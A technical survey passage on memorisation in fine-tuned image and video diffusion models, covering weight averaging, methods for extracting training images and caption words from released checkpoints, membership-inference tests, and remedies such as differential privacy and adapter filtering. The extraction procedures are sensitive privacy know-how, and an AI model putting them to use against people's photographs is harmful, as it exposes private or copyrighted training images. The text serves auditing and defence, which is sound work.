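The choice of optimiser can also matter more than the stopping point. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Wang, Wang and Cai, Muon reached the target quality after 8,000 steps and 5 per cent copying after 28,000. AdamW took 14,000 and 124,000 steps, leaving a much wider window for stopping. They then started with Muon and gradually switched to a simpler update once the images were good enough. Under the same limit on copying, the best checkpoints had an average FID of 86.1 with Muon, 81.9 with AdamW and 75.6 with the gradual switch.

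### Averaging weights

An exponential moving average (EMA) keeps a second, smoothed copy of the weights during training. After every step, it moves slightly towards the current weights θ:

θ_avg ← β θ_avg + (1 − β) θ

Kandinsky Lab (2025), in *Kandinsky 5.0*, fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter video model on about 2,800 videos and 45,000 images, and saw overfitting after roughly 10,000 steps. No batch size is reported with that figure, so we can't calculate how many times the model saw each example. For five-second videos, the best result came from the EMA weights after 10,000 steps.

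The value of β has to suit the length of the run. Kandinsky Lab used 0.9999 for pretraining. With that value, an average that starts from the base model still consists of 95 per cent base weights after 500 steps (0.9999^500), so a short DreamBooth run would seem to have learned almost nothing. With β = 0.99, the share is below 1 per cent.

Model souping averages the weights of several separately fine-tuned models. Kandinsky Lab used it for images after full fine-tuning on all 153,000 selected pictures gave poor results, including images that matched their prompts less well. They divided the pictures into nine themes, such as people and nature, and each theme into two to nine smaller groups. They fine-tuned a model on each group at batch size 64 and stopped when distorted shapes or odd colours appeared in test images. They then averaged the models within each theme, weighting each by the square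 root of its group's size, and averaged the nine results. For example, the weights for groups of 10,000 and 2,500 pictures would be two thirds and one third.

For video, researchers trained one model on each of nine themes, then averaged the models with equal weight. The separate models tended to overfit and produce artefacts, but their average did not. In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred the average to the ordinary fine-tuned model for visual quality and consistent motion, and the two matched prompts equally well. One likely reason is that a quirk learned by only one of the nine models shrinks to about a ninth in the average, while improvements common to all nine remain.

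The same reasoning suggests that averaging could weaken copies, but Kandinsky Lab did not measure copying. *Diffusion Soup* (2024) reports that averaging separately trained models reduces memorisation and improves agreement with prompts. The owner can later remove one part of the training data by leaving the model trained on it out of the average. In the paper's tests, this lowered an automatic preference score from 0.45 to 0.44 at worst.

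The average of two LoRA corrections is (A_1B_1 + A_2B_2)/2, and averaging the A and B matrices separately gives a different result. Souping also requires training data that can be divided into useful groups, which isn't possible with five photographs of one dog. An averaged model should go through the same tests as any other checkpoint, because it can still reproduce an image that appears in several groups.

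## How training images are recovered from a released model

A determined user may be able to recover training images from a checkpoint that produces no copies in ordinary use. Anyone who downloads it can try thousands of seeds, modify the sampler or compare the weights with those of the base model. Publishers have good reason to try these methods before release. Artists also have reason to try them, because a model that returns a near-exact copy of a painting almost certainly trained on some copy of it, though what this proves in court is a separate question.

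### What an auditor has to work with

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Outputs only, through a website or app | Choose prompts, collect many outputs and, on some services, supply a starting picture |
| The fine-tuned weights | Also fix the seed, add and remove noise at will, and read the model's noise predictions |
| The fine-tuned and base weights | Also measure what fine-tuning changed |

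A publisher has all of this, plus the training images and captions. An artist usually has only the paintings and whatever access the model's owner allows. But a LoRA adapter does not work without its base model, so anyone who can run a downloaded adapter has the weights of both. For fully fine-tuned models, Wu and colleagues note that the download page usually names the base model. They also assume by default that the auditor knows the training caption, and knowing it makes a large difference to the results.

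### The original attack

In their 2023 extraction study, Carlini and colleagues recovered training images from Stable Diffusion using only known captions and the model's outputs. They chose the 350,000 most duplicated images in the training set and generated 500 outputs from each image's caption, 175 million in total. They then searched for groups of nearly identical outputs, as described earlier. This recovered 94 training images to within a pixel distance of 0.15, and inspection by eye raised the count to 109, or about one in 3,200 of the images tested. In 58 per cent of the recovered images, the main subject was a recognisable person.

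The number of images recovered depends heavily on which images Carlini and colleagues tried. Most of those they recovered had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, and they recovered none of the 10,000 most unusual images. They recovered images at a higher rate from Google's Imagen, including 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images they tried and 3 of 500 unusual images that appeared only once in its training data. They attribute the difference to Imagen's larger network, longer training and smaller dataset.

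### Searching without captions or with fewer outputs

Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, later matched the original attack while running the network several orders of magnitude fewer times. Webster also described "template verbatims", outputs that reproduce most of a training image but not all of it. Whole-image comparisons can miss these, so an auditor has to find the matching image and mask out the part that differs. Newer models still produced them, including some whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data.

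Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, removed the need for captions by using cycles of adding and removing noise, as Verma and colleagues did with a small face model. In one run on Stable Diffusion 1.4, they started from an unrelated photograph and ran 10,000 cycles. The picture became a room with a yellow chair, remained so for over 2,000 cycles, then changed to a room with a white couch. Both rooms came from templates that online shops use to display wall art, and Somepalli and colleagues had already traced them to duplicated training images. The artwork on the walls kept changing while the room stayed fixed, which fits Webster's description of a template.

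The amount of noise added in each cycle determines what this method finds. With too little, the picture fades to a plain colour or an oscillating pattern. Moderate noise produces logos and web graphics, and stronger noise produces detailed photographs. Maximum noise leaves nothing of the previous picture, so each cycle generates a fresh sample.

Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MGE*, steer the sampler towards pictures that look like training data. At each chosen step, they take the model's current estimate of the clean image and calculate how accurately the model denoises it. A low error suggests a training image. They turn this error into a probability P that the image was in the training set, then adjust the predicted noise to raise P:

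ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t) − s σ_t ∇ log P

The gradient ∇ shows which changes to x_t would raise P fastest, and s sets the size of those changes. On its own, this tends to produce poor pictures that still score highly. Mei and colleagues therefore average the gradient over four altered versions of the estimate, with changes such as shifted colours or a missing patch. On CIFAR-10, this raised the number of recovered images from 18 to 141 in about 131,000 outputs. Ordinary sampling recovered at most 55. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the full method recovered 27 images from 250,000 outputs, and ordinary sampling recovered 7.

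None of these results comes from a model fine-tuned on a few pictures. Cyclic denoising and MGE need no base model, so they could suit an auditor who has only the fine-tuned weights. But they may also recover images the base model had memorised. If the base model is available, running the same search on it would show which images came from fine-tuning.

### Using the base model to find the fine-tuning data

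FineXtract, the method that Wu and colleagues developed for fine-tuned models, uses the difference between the two sets of weights. It assumes that the fine-tuned model's distribution is a blend of the base model's distribution and that of the training data, q:

p_tuned(x) ∝ p_base(x)^(1−λ) q(x)^λ

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with training. At 0, the model is still the base model, and at 1, it generates only training data. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. A diffusion model's predicted noise is proportional to the slope of the log-probability, so the predictions blend in the same way:

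ε_tuned = (1 − λ) ε_base + λ ε_q

An auditor can compute ε_tuned and ε_base, and solving for the unknown gives

ε_q = ε_tuned + (w − 1)(ε_tuned − ε_base), with w = 1/λ

Suppose that for one value in the picture, the base model predicts noise of 0.2, the fine-tuned model predicts 0.3 and λ is 0.25. Then w is 4, and the prediction for the training data is 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.6. Fine-tuning moved the prediction a quarter of the way from 0.2 to 0.6, and the formula covers the rest. After longer training, λ is closer to 1, so w is smaller and the formula extrapolates less. After a short run, w has to be large, which also magnifies any error in the assumed blend. In the tests, setting w too high produced unrealistic pictures.

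If the auditor knows the caption c, the formula becomes

ε_q(c) ≈ ε_tuned(c) + (w′ − 1)[ε_tuned(c) − ε_base(∅)] + k ε_base(∅)

Here w′ is the guidance strength and k sets the size of a small correction. Ordinary classifier-free guidance subtracts the fine-tuned model's own prediction without a caption. That prediction may have moved towards the training images, so subtracting it can cancel part of the signal. Subtracting the base model's prediction instead avoids this problem.

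The derivation is only a rough guide to the best settings. It implies that k should not be negative, but a value of −0.02 worked best in practice. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because nobody knows the true value of w′. They set w′ to 3 for DreamBooth and 5 for LoRA.

The last step is to choose among the outputs. For a model trained on five photographs, FineXtract generates 250 images and compares every pair by SSCD. It raises the similarity threshold until the images form five groups, then returns the most typical image from each group. This requires knowing or guessing the number of training images. On an A100 graphics processor, each image takes 3.4 seconds, the same as with ordinary guidance, so generating all 250 takes about 14 minutes. Holding both models raises memory use from about 12 to 16 gigabytes.

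### How many images FineXtract recovers

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on four to six photographs of each of 30 objects and ten paintings by each of 20 painters. They trained on each image 200 times at batch size 1, and the LoRA adapters had rank 64. They also tested ten models from Hugging Face whose training images were public. The table gives the share of training images recovered at each SSCD threshold, first with ordinary guidance and then with FineXtract. Both methods used the same grouping step.

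| Fine-tuned model | Recovered at 0.7 | Recovered at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth, objects | 15% → 25% | 36% → 45% |
| LoRA, objects | 1% → 4% | 5% → 18% |
| DreamBooth, paintings | 3% → 6% | 11% → 22% |
| LoRA, paintings | 0% → 1% | 1% → 5% |
| DreamBooth, Hugging Face | 4% → 13% | 20% → 38% |
| LoRA, Hugging Face | 0% → 2% | 4% → 11% |

According to its abstract, FineXtract extracts about 20 per cent of the fine-tuning data in most cases. That is a fair summary only at the looser threshold, where the six results average 23 per cent. At the stricter threshold of 0.7, the average is 8.5 per cent, and only the DreamBooth objects exceed 20 per cent. The abstract's figure also understates the risk of releasing a DreamBooth model of a single subject, since FineXtract recovered a quarter of the training photographs in that case even at 0.7.

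The Hugging Face results matter because other people had trained those models for their own purposes. But ten models are a small sample, and the LoRA adapters may have leaked less partly because they had larger training sets. Among the models that Wu and colleagues could name, the DreamBooth models had five or six training images each, and the adapters had 14, 22 and 138.

These rates count only the images that FineXtract returns, for example five images for a model trained on five photographs. Before release, a publisher can run a stricter test by comparing the training photographs with all 250 outputs, which may reveal copies that the grouping step discarded.

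### Recovering the caption

Wu and colleagues tested how much the caption helps extraction, using models fine-tuned with DreamBooth on the work of four painters. At the 0.6 threshold, FineXtract recovered 35 per cent of the paintings with the full caption, 15 per cent with a three-word caption inferred from the weights, and none with an empty caption.

The caption can leave a trace in the weights because cross-attention multiplies a weight matrix by the caption's embedding. In the simplest case, every image has the same one-word caption with embedding e. Each step of plain gradient descent then changes the matrix by some vector times e, so the total change after training has the form

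ΔW = g eᵀ

where g is a vector that collects the effects of all the steps. An auditor can multiply ΔW by the embedding of any candidate word. Among embeddings of equal length, the result is largest for the one that points in the same direction as e, which identifies the training word.

Real captions have several words, and the usual optimisers do not follow this rule exactly. Wu and colleagues therefore combine about 20 layers, extract the main direction before and after fine-tuning, and search for real words that match the difference. The search takes about two minutes. For the caption "art style of High Renaissance leonardo da vinci", it returned "leonardo confident paintings". It often found the artist's name in longer captions too, but it returned unrelated words for a very long description of Matisse's style.

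Leaving the caption off the download page therefore only partly protects the training images. Many DreamBooth captions are also easy to guess, because the owner has to tell users which rare word produces the subject.

### Larger collections and altered training images

FineXtract recovered a smaller share of the images as the training set grew. Its success also depended on the type of collection. When Wu and colleagues trained models on five photographs of an object and five paintings together, the success rate at 0.6 fell from 55 to 18 per cent. Mixing images this way has a drawback as a defence, because the models also learned the material less well, and their DINO likeness to the training images fell from 0.533 to 0.266.

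Training a model on five painters instead of one lowered average similarity from 0.449 to 0.388, but the success rate at a similarity threshold of 0.6 hardly changed, going from 22 to 23 per cent. Wu and colleagues describe extraction as becoming harder, but only the fall in average similarity supports this.

They also tested two ways of altering the training images. Cutout removes a square from each picture, and RandAugment applies random distortions such as stronger contrast.

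| Training images | Recovered at 0.6 | Likeness (DINO) | Image quality (CLIP-IQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 35% | 0.458 | 0.525 |
| Cutout | 8% | 0.460 | 0.487 |
| RandAugment | 3% | 0.435 | 0.479 |

Both ways of altering the training images greatly reduced extraction, but the models also learned to reproduce the alterations. Their outputs had missing squares or harsh colours, and Wu and colleagues judged them largely unusable. The quality scores fell by less than a tenth, so they understate the damage. The lower extraction rates may also overstate the protection, because a copied portrait with a missing square can still identify the person even if the gap pushes its SSCD score below the threshold.

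### Why membership inference needs less memorisation

To extract a photograph, an auditor has to get the model to generate nearly all of it. In membership inference, the auditor already has the photograph and only needs to decide whether the model was trained on it. A slight but consistent difference between how the model processes training images and other images can be enough.

Carlini and colleagues tested how well training images could be recovered or identified on CIFAR-10, using models that each trained on a random half of the images. They generated about a million images from 16 models and found reproductions of 1,280 training images, or 2.5 per cent of the collection. On similar models, a test for whether an image had been used in training identified 71 per cent of the training images while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others.

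The test compares an image's denoising loss with its losses in reference models, only some of which were trained on the image. It worked best at noise levels between 50 and 300 out of 1,000, because any picture is easy to denoise at lower levels and hard to denoise at higher ones. Duplicates are the easiest images to extract, but they were the hardest to classify with this test, because an identical copy might have been in the training half when the tested one was not.

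Training reference models takes a lot of compute for a large base model but little for a small fine-tuning set. A publisher could fine-tune several versions, each without some of the photographs, and run the same test. An artist can rarely do this, because it requires the rest of the training set.

### Testing fine-tuned image models

Without reference models, the loss alone is almost useless. Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, instead measure whether other captions could improve the model's prediction. They add known noise ε to the picture and record the model's error with the original caption c_0. They then record how the prediction moves with another caption c:

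r = ε_θ(x_t, c_0) − ε

δ = ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, c_0)

v = (r · δ) / ‖δ‖

If v is negative, a small move towards the other caption's prediction would reduce the error. Training has already made much of this improvement for images in the training set, so v tends to be less negative for them. The method, LoFIT, averages v over many captions and noise levels. It needs the model's noise predictions, which ordinary image services do not provide.

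Cha and colleagues split each dataset at random into training images and controls, so the two groups should not differ systematically in subject or style. They then fine-tuned the whole denoising network. In the table, AUC is the chance that a training image scores above a control.

| Model and training set | Exposures of each image | AUC, loss alone | AUC, LoFIT | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
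| Stable Diffusion 1.4, 10,000 Flickr photographs | 32 | 0.524 | 0.935 | 45% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2,500 COCO photographs | 102 | 0.527 | 0.954 | 48% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, 416 Pokémon pictures | 123 | 0.576 | 0.896 | 27% |
| SDXL, 10,000 Flickr photographs | 32 | 0.514 | 0.978 | 72% |

LoFIT identified 87.5 per cent of the Flickr photographs used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 when each photograph was used 64 times instead of 32. Cha and colleagues did not count how many photographs the model copied, but it probably copied few, since Gu and colleagues found almost no copies after training on 2,000 images with more exposures of each.

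The auditor again needs the original caption. When an automatic captioning model supplied the captions, the AUC for the Flickr photographs fell from 0.935 to 0.641. On the pretrained Stable Diffusion 1.5, the AUC was only 0.602 even with the original captions. An artist can therefore learn much more from this test about a small fine-tuned model than about the large model it was built on.

### Testing an image service from outside

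Some services let users upload a picture and generate variations of it. In *GenAI Confessions*, Bohacek and Farid (2025) used this feature for membership inference. They photographed outdoor scenes around San Francisco and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 100 of the pictures for 100 steps, at the training script's default batch size. Another 100 photographs of similar scenes served as controls.

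The researchers uploaded each photograph with its caption and generated ten variations at each of six strengths, from almost no change to ignoring the upload completely. For each strength, they recorded the smallest DreamSim distance to the uploaded photograph. Variations of training photographs stayed closer to the original than variations of other photographs did. A simple classifier using these six distances was right 85 per cent of the time. The paper labels this figure "equal error rate", but it is evidently the accuracy. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the classifier identified 74 per cent of the training photographs.

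When Bohacek and Farid trained for 1,000 steps instead, the variations looked like the training photographs at almost every strength, which they interpret as memorisation. The test could already detect the training photographs after the shorter run, which had not reached that stage.

The 74 per cent figure is less certain than it looks. Each test split held about 40 pictures from outside the training set, so one false alarm would give a false-alarm rate of about 2.5 per cent. Half of these pictures were synthetic images from DALL·E, which may be easier to distinguish from real photographs. The same classifier reached 93 per cent accuracy on 74 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 is known to have memorised, but all the controls in that test were synthetic.

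False alarms add up when an artist tests many works. With 200 paintings and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the test would flag about two by chance even if the model had trained on none of them. Twenty flagged paintings would be much stronger evidence, provided the rate holds for that artist's work. Unpublished paintings from the same period are good controls for checking the rate.

### Video

*VidLeaks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three text-to-video models using only their outputs. An automatic captioning system describes a clip, and the model generates several videos from the description. VidLeaks combines two scores. One compares the generated frames with the closest key frames of the original clip. The other measures how much the scene's stability varies between the generated videos, since a memorised clip should give more consistent results.

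Wang and colleagues varied how much the auditor knows, from the easiest case, where the auditor has examples of clips that were and were not in the training set, to the hardest, where the auditor has only the clip being tested. Each cell in the table gives the AUC, then the share of training clips the auditor identifies while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the other clips.

| Model | Labelled examples | Only the clip | Control that never queries the model |
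|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 0.93, 50% | 0.83, 13% | 0.68, 3% |
| Mira | 0.87, 12% | 0.78, 5% | 0.82, 7% |
| InstructVideo | 0.98, 45% | 0.97, 62% | 0.75, 2% |

The training clips came from one collection and the comparison clips from another, so a classifier might learn to tell the collections apart instead of detecting memorisation. To measure this, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on the original clips alone, without any output from the video models (last column). For Mira, this classifier did almost as well as VidLeaks with labelled examples, so there is little evidence that VidLeaks detected memorisation in that model.

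The margin is much larger for AnimateDiff and InstructVideo. Wang and colleagues treat the control as an upper limit on how much the differences between the collections can explain. But the control used only one kind of video feature, and a better classifier might separate the collections more accurately.

Another reason for caution is that, on AnimateDiff, VidLeaks worked better with automatic descriptions (AUC 0.93) than with the captions used in training (AUC 0.89). Wang and colleagues suggest that the automatic descriptions are more detailed and so bring out more of what the model has memorised. But these descriptions could also make differences between the two collections easier to detect. Randomly splitting one collection, as in the LoFIT tests, would largely remove this doubt.

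### Newer models

The 2026 extraction results above still come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and from smaller models. FineXtract also works on the newer SDXL. In DreamBooth tests on four painters, it recovered 25 per cent of the paintings at the 0.6 threshold, while ordinary guidance recovered 10 per cent.

*Where Flow Matching Leaks* (2026) explains that some established membership tests do not transfer directly to models that use flow matching, such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, because the tests depend on the step-by-step denoising of older diffusion models. It derives the point between image and noise where the membership signal should be strongest, which depends on the statistics of the data. A test that reuses the noise level that worked for earlier versions of Stable Diffusion could therefore miss training images in a newer model.

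## How to reduce copying, and what each remedy costs

A publisher who finds copies in a fine-tuned model can add training images, vary the captions or stop training earlier. These steps don't help a platform that hosts other people's adapters, or an owner who has only five photographs. Other remedies change the training images, the weight updates, the finished weights or the sampling process. Remedies that act later usually need less access to the training data, but they leave more doubt about whether the copy is gone.

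### A comparison on the same adapters

Yu and colleagues compared remedies from all four stages on LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained each adapter on about 800 Pokémon pictures, a set of celebrity portraits or about 1,000 artworks, and added the 50 planted images, each repeated 50 times. The repeats made up about three quarters of the training examples in the Pokémon set, so this test is harsher than training on most real collections would be.

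The first figure in each cell is the SSCD score between the outputs and the planted images they should resemble. The second is caption agreement.

| Remedy | Stage | Pokémon | Portraits | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.76, 33.2 | 0.93, 29.5 | 0.83, 31.5 |
| Removing repeats | Before training | 0.65, 33.3 | 0.53, 29.5 | 0.71, 31.3 |
| Differentially private training | During training | 0.60, 32.0 | 0.62, 28.9 | 0.69, 30.9 |
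| Filtering the adapter | Finished weights | 0.54, 32.4 | 0.44, 31.2 | 0.49, 33.5 |
| Adding random words to the prompt | Sampling | 0.72, 32.2 | 0.74, 29.1 | 0.76, 31.3 |
| Delaying or reversing guidance | Sampling | 0.79, 33.2 | 0.71, 29.7 | 0.82, 31.6 |
| Steering away from the training images | Sampling | 0.50, 33.1 | 0.40, 29.7 | 0.46, 31.6 |

Each score summarises many outputs, so individual copies could still score above 0.7 in any row. The ranking also depends on the base model. On SDXL, removing repeats worked best for portraits, scoring 0.56, compared with 0.67 for the filter.

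### Removing repeats and hiding pixels

Removing repeats has almost no downside. In this test, it changed caption agreement by at most 0.15 points on Stable Diffusion 1.5. But the artworks still scored 0.71 afterwards, even though each planted image should have appeared only once. Either the search missed some repeats, or the adapters trained long enough to copy images that weren't repeated.

An older idea is to train on damaged images, so that the model never sees a complete picture it could copy. In *Ambient Diffusion*, Daras, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained models on images with most of their pixels missing. Suppose 2,000 of a picture's 10,000 pixels survive. Each training step hides perhaps 200 more, and the model predicts the whole picture. The loss counts errors on all 2,000 surviving pixels, including the 200 just hidden. The model receives a map of the missing pixels, but the map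 does not show which 200 count towards the loss, so the lowest loss comes from filling every gap as well as possible.

This differs from the Cutout defence in the previous section, which taught models to draw missing squares. The damage also has to stay the same throughout training. If each pass removed a new random 80 per cent of the pixels, the model would have seen about 99 per cent of every picture after 20 passes.

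Daras and colleagues fine-tuned the image model DeepFloyd IF on 3,000 celebrity portraits. After ordinary fine-tuning, many outputs were nearly identical to training portraits. When they removed 80 per cent of the pixels from the training portraits and added noise, the example outputs were new faces of somewhat lower quality. That loss of quality may be unacceptable to someone who needs sharp product pictures. The method makes more sense for medical scans, where a copied image could violate a patient's privacy.

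Earlier sections cover other changes to training, such as MemControl, random weights and prior preservation.

### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any single training item can affect the finished model. Take any outcome, such as a membership test flagging a certain photograph, or a copy of that photograph appearing among 100 outputs. The guarantee is

P(outcome if the photograph was in training) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome if it was not) + δ

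A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. At ε = 1, the factor e^ε is 2.7, so a membership test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of other images could identify at most about 2.7 per cent of the training images. At ε = 3, the limit is about 20 per cent. LoFIT, the membership test from the previous section, identified 45 per cent of one set of training photographs at the same 1 per cent false-alarm rate, which a guarantee of ε = 3 would have ruled out. At ε = 8, the factor is nearly 3,000, so the guarantee barely limits such a test.

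Training achieves this by changing how each batch updates the weights. Let g_i be the gradient from image i, meaning the change to the weights that this image calls for. The method shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, adds the gradients together, adds random noise and divides by the batch size B:

update = (1/B) [ Σ_i g_i × min(1, C/‖g_i‖) + noise ]

Limiting each photograph's influence on training stops an unusual one from having an outsized effect, and adding noise hides what remains of its contribution. Training only an adapter helps because the noise then affects far fewer parameters.

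The differential privacy guarantee weakens quickly when an image appears more than once. For k copies, the factor rises from e^ε to e^(kε), so 50 copies at ε = 0.1 give e^5, or about 148. The planted images are therefore a particularly hard case for differential privacy. On portraits, it reduced the SSCD score less than removing repeats did, and caption agreement fell by 0.6 to 1.2 points across the three collections. The scores don't measure the strength of the guarantee, which depends on ε and δ. It is best to remove repeats before using differential privacy and, if the aim is to protect people, to treat all pictures of one person as a single item.

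The same arithmetic makes a strong guarantee almost useless for personalisation. Suppose someone trains on five photographs of a dog with ε = 1, and the base model would draw that exact dog once in a million outputs. Ignoring δ, the fine-tuned model could draw it at most about 148 times in a million. To learn the dog, a model must depend heavily on those five photographs, which differential privacy prevents. With thousands of scans, a model can learn what they have in common without depending much on any one of them.

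### Filtering a finished adapter

A platform that hosts adapters usually has neither the training images nor any control over training. Yu and colleagues designed Base-Anchored Filtering for this situation. The filter needs only the adapter and its base model.

The filter first splits the adapter's correction to each weight matrix into simple parts:

ΔW = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each part detects one pattern in the layer's input, v_i, and adds one pattern to its output, u_i, with strength σ_i. The filter splits the base model's own matrix in the same way and keeps its K strongest parts, enough to account for 85 per cent of the matrix's total squared strength. It then gives each part of the adapter a score:

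a_i = (share of u_i within the base model's main output patterns) × (share of v_i within its main input patterns)

For a matrix with m rows and n columns, a random part would score K²/(mn) on average. If the matrix is 1,000 by 1,000 and K is 400, the average is 0.16. The strict version of the filter keeps a part with shares of 0.7 and 0.5, which scores 0.35, and removes one with shares of 0.3 and 0.4, which scores 0.12. A softer version keeps every part but multiplies its strength by its score.

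The reasoning is that a new style can mostly reuse patterns the base model already has, while the details of a particular photograph need new ones. Yu and colleagues tested this by splitting adapters trained on data with planted images into high-scoring and low-scoring parts. When they kept only the high-scoring parts, similarity to the planted images fell to the base model's level, and an automatic measure of visual appeal stayed high. The low-scoring parts alone produced outputs that still resembled the planted images but looked worse.

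This is better evidence for the idea than the results of the softer version. Every score in the softer version is below 1, so it weakens the whole adapter, which might reduce copying by itself. None of the six rival remedies in the comparison simply weakens the adapter. Caption agreement also measures only part of what the adapter loses, because an output can match the words "a small blue creature" very well after the adapter has lost the Pokémon style.

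Yu and colleagues also filtered 20 adapters from Civitai, a site where users share models. The adapters reproduced anime characters, celebrities and particular styles, and their training images were unavailable. Ten raters judged which of five methods best suppressed the copyrighted character, and the filter came first for all 20 adapters. But a recognisable character is not necessarily a copy of a training picture, and someone who downloads a Goku adapter wants it to draw Goku. The result shows that the filter can remove what an adapter learned, but not whether it can remove copied pictures while keeping the character.

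### Does editing the weights remove a copy or hide it?

Yu and colleagues tested the filtered adapters with captions, but a copy could remain in the weights and reappear with some other input. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding Dori* that this happens after pruning. They studied two pruning methods, NeMo and Wanda, which set to zero the weights that respond most strongly to the captions of memorised images. They tested both on the pretrained Stable Diffusion 1.4, using captions known to make it reproduce training images.

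After pruning, the original captions no longer produced copies. Kowalczuk and colleagues then replaced the caption with an input embedding, which they optimised to reproduce the training image. The table takes the highest SSCD score among ten outputs for each image and reports the median across images.

| Model and images | Original caption | Optimised input |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy, memorised images | 0.90 | – |
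| NeMo, memorised images | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Wanda, memorised images | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, memorised images | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| No remedy, images not memorised | 0.17 | 0.48 |

Starting from 100 random points, the search found 100 widely scattered inputs that all reproduced one memorised image, so the optimised inputs did not have to resemble the original caption. Pruning more weights did not solve the problem either. Removing a single image completely with Wanda meant deleting about 10 per cent of the weights in the layers it edits, and the model could then no longer reliably draw related things.

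Optimised numbers can supply a picture themselves, as they did when Saglietti and colleagues made a frozen model reproduce QR codes. Here, though, most of the difference must come from the weights, because the same 50-step search raised the score of images that were not memorised to only 0.48, well short of a copy (last row of the table). The search needs the training image as its target, so it shows that information about the picture survives, but not that someone without the picture could recover it.

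Pruning may be enough for a service that accepts only typed prompts, but a patient who wants a scan erased from a downloadable model has reason to demand more than pruning.

Kowalczuk and colleagues propose adversarial fine-tuning, which repeatedly searches for inputs that trigger a memorised image and trains the model to produce different pictures from them. The training also includes ordinary captioned images, which preserve the model's other abilities. After five passes, the search no longer recovered copies, and FID improved slightly, from 14.4 to 13.6. The method requires a list of the memorised images, and they tested it on images from the original training, not from fine-tuning.

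The owner of a small fine-tuned model can remove a picture more simply by deleting it from the training set and fine-tuning the base model again. Editing the weights is more useful when the training data is missing or retraining costs too much.

### Why guidance pulls outputs towards a training image

Sampling remedies change how the model generates each picture without changing its weights. Most weaken the caption's effect, because classifier-free guidance can turn a slight pull towards a training image into a copy. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) explains how this happens.

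Suppose a model has memorised the image x* for a certain caption. Sampling begins with pure noise. Given the caption, the model's first estimate of the clean image is already close to x*. Without the caption, nothing in the noise points to one training image over another, so the estimate is close to their average, μ. Guidance with weight w combines the two:

x̂ = μ + w(x* − μ)

At w = 7.5, a common setting, the guided estimate lies 7.5 times as far from the average as the training image does. If one number in the latent is 0 on average and 0.4 in the training image, the guided estimate is 3.0. The sampler uses this exaggerated estimate to produce the next, slightly less noisy mixture. The model makes both of its next predictions from that mixture, so even the one without a caption begins to move towards x*. Once both predictions equal x*, guidance has no difference left to exaggerate, and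 the sampler produces a copy of the training image.

Kim, Kim and Lee checked this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 446 captions and their training images. They counted a caption as memorised if at least one of 20 outputs scored above 0.7 on SSCD, which was true of 135 captions. For these, the captioned estimate was closer to the training image from the first step onward. The derivation assumes that the model makes the best possible predictions, which real models only approximate.

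For the same reason, changing the guidance makes no difference if the model predicts x* both with and without the caption, which can happen after long training on a single photograph.

### Delayed guidance

*Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* proposes leaving guidance off until the pull towards the training image has weakened. Guidance is switched on when the difference between the captioned and uncaptioned predictions drops sharply. In one example, switching it on at noise level 779 of 1,000 still produced the training image, but switching it on one step later, at 759, produced a new picture. A stronger variant uses negative guidance before the switch to push the sample away from the caption.

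The main test used Stable Diffusion 2.1 fine-tuned on 10,000 captioned web images, following Somepalli and colleagues. For this model, the right moment was about halfway through denoising for every prompt. A second test used a model fine-tuned on 100,000 images. Similarity is the 95th percentile of SSCD scores.

| Training images | Similarity | Caption agreement | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.650 → 0.286 | 0.303 → 0.298 | 16.8 → 19.8 |
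| 100,000 | 0.395 → 0.286 | 0.314 → 0.309 | 11.5 → 16.1 |

With 10,000 images, delaying guidance removed a serious copying problem and raised FID by a modest 3.0 points. With 100,000, FID rose more, by 4.6 points, even though there was less copying to prevent. Many of those outputs shared only a style with the training images, and even the 95th percentile of similarity was below the usual thresholds for copying. On the smaller set, negative guidance lowered similarity only to 0.381 but improved FID to 15.7.

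Applying the remedy to every prompt would be wasteful, and ordinary prompts have no clear moment to switch. A service therefore has to detect memorised prompts first, for instance by measuring how large an effect the caption has at the first step. The right moment to switch also varies between models, and in some models between prompts and even seeds. Switching too late gives pictures that hardly follow the caption.

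In Yu and colleagues' comparison, this remedy barely reduced copying in the Pokémon and artwork adapters. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that if planted images dominate the training set, the prediction without a caption may also have moved towards them, so switching the caption off helps little.

### Suppressing a few attention heads

Delayed guidance removes the caption's whole influence for part of the process, whereas *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* targets only a few attention heads. Each cross-attention layer contains several heads, which draw on the caption separately. For memorised images, a few heads in the first four of the 16 layers responded unusually strongly to the caption. Suppressing the three strongest heads in a layer greatly reduced copying, while suppressing the three weakest had almost no effect.

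Switching a head off entirely also discards useful information. The method instead compares the head's output with the caption, H_c, and without it, H_u. It then removes only the part of H_c that lies along the difference R = H_c − H_u:

H_new = H_c − λ (H_c · R / ‖R‖²) R

λ sets the strength and is normally 1. The method picks the heads at the first denoising step and keeps them until the end, so it adds little time.

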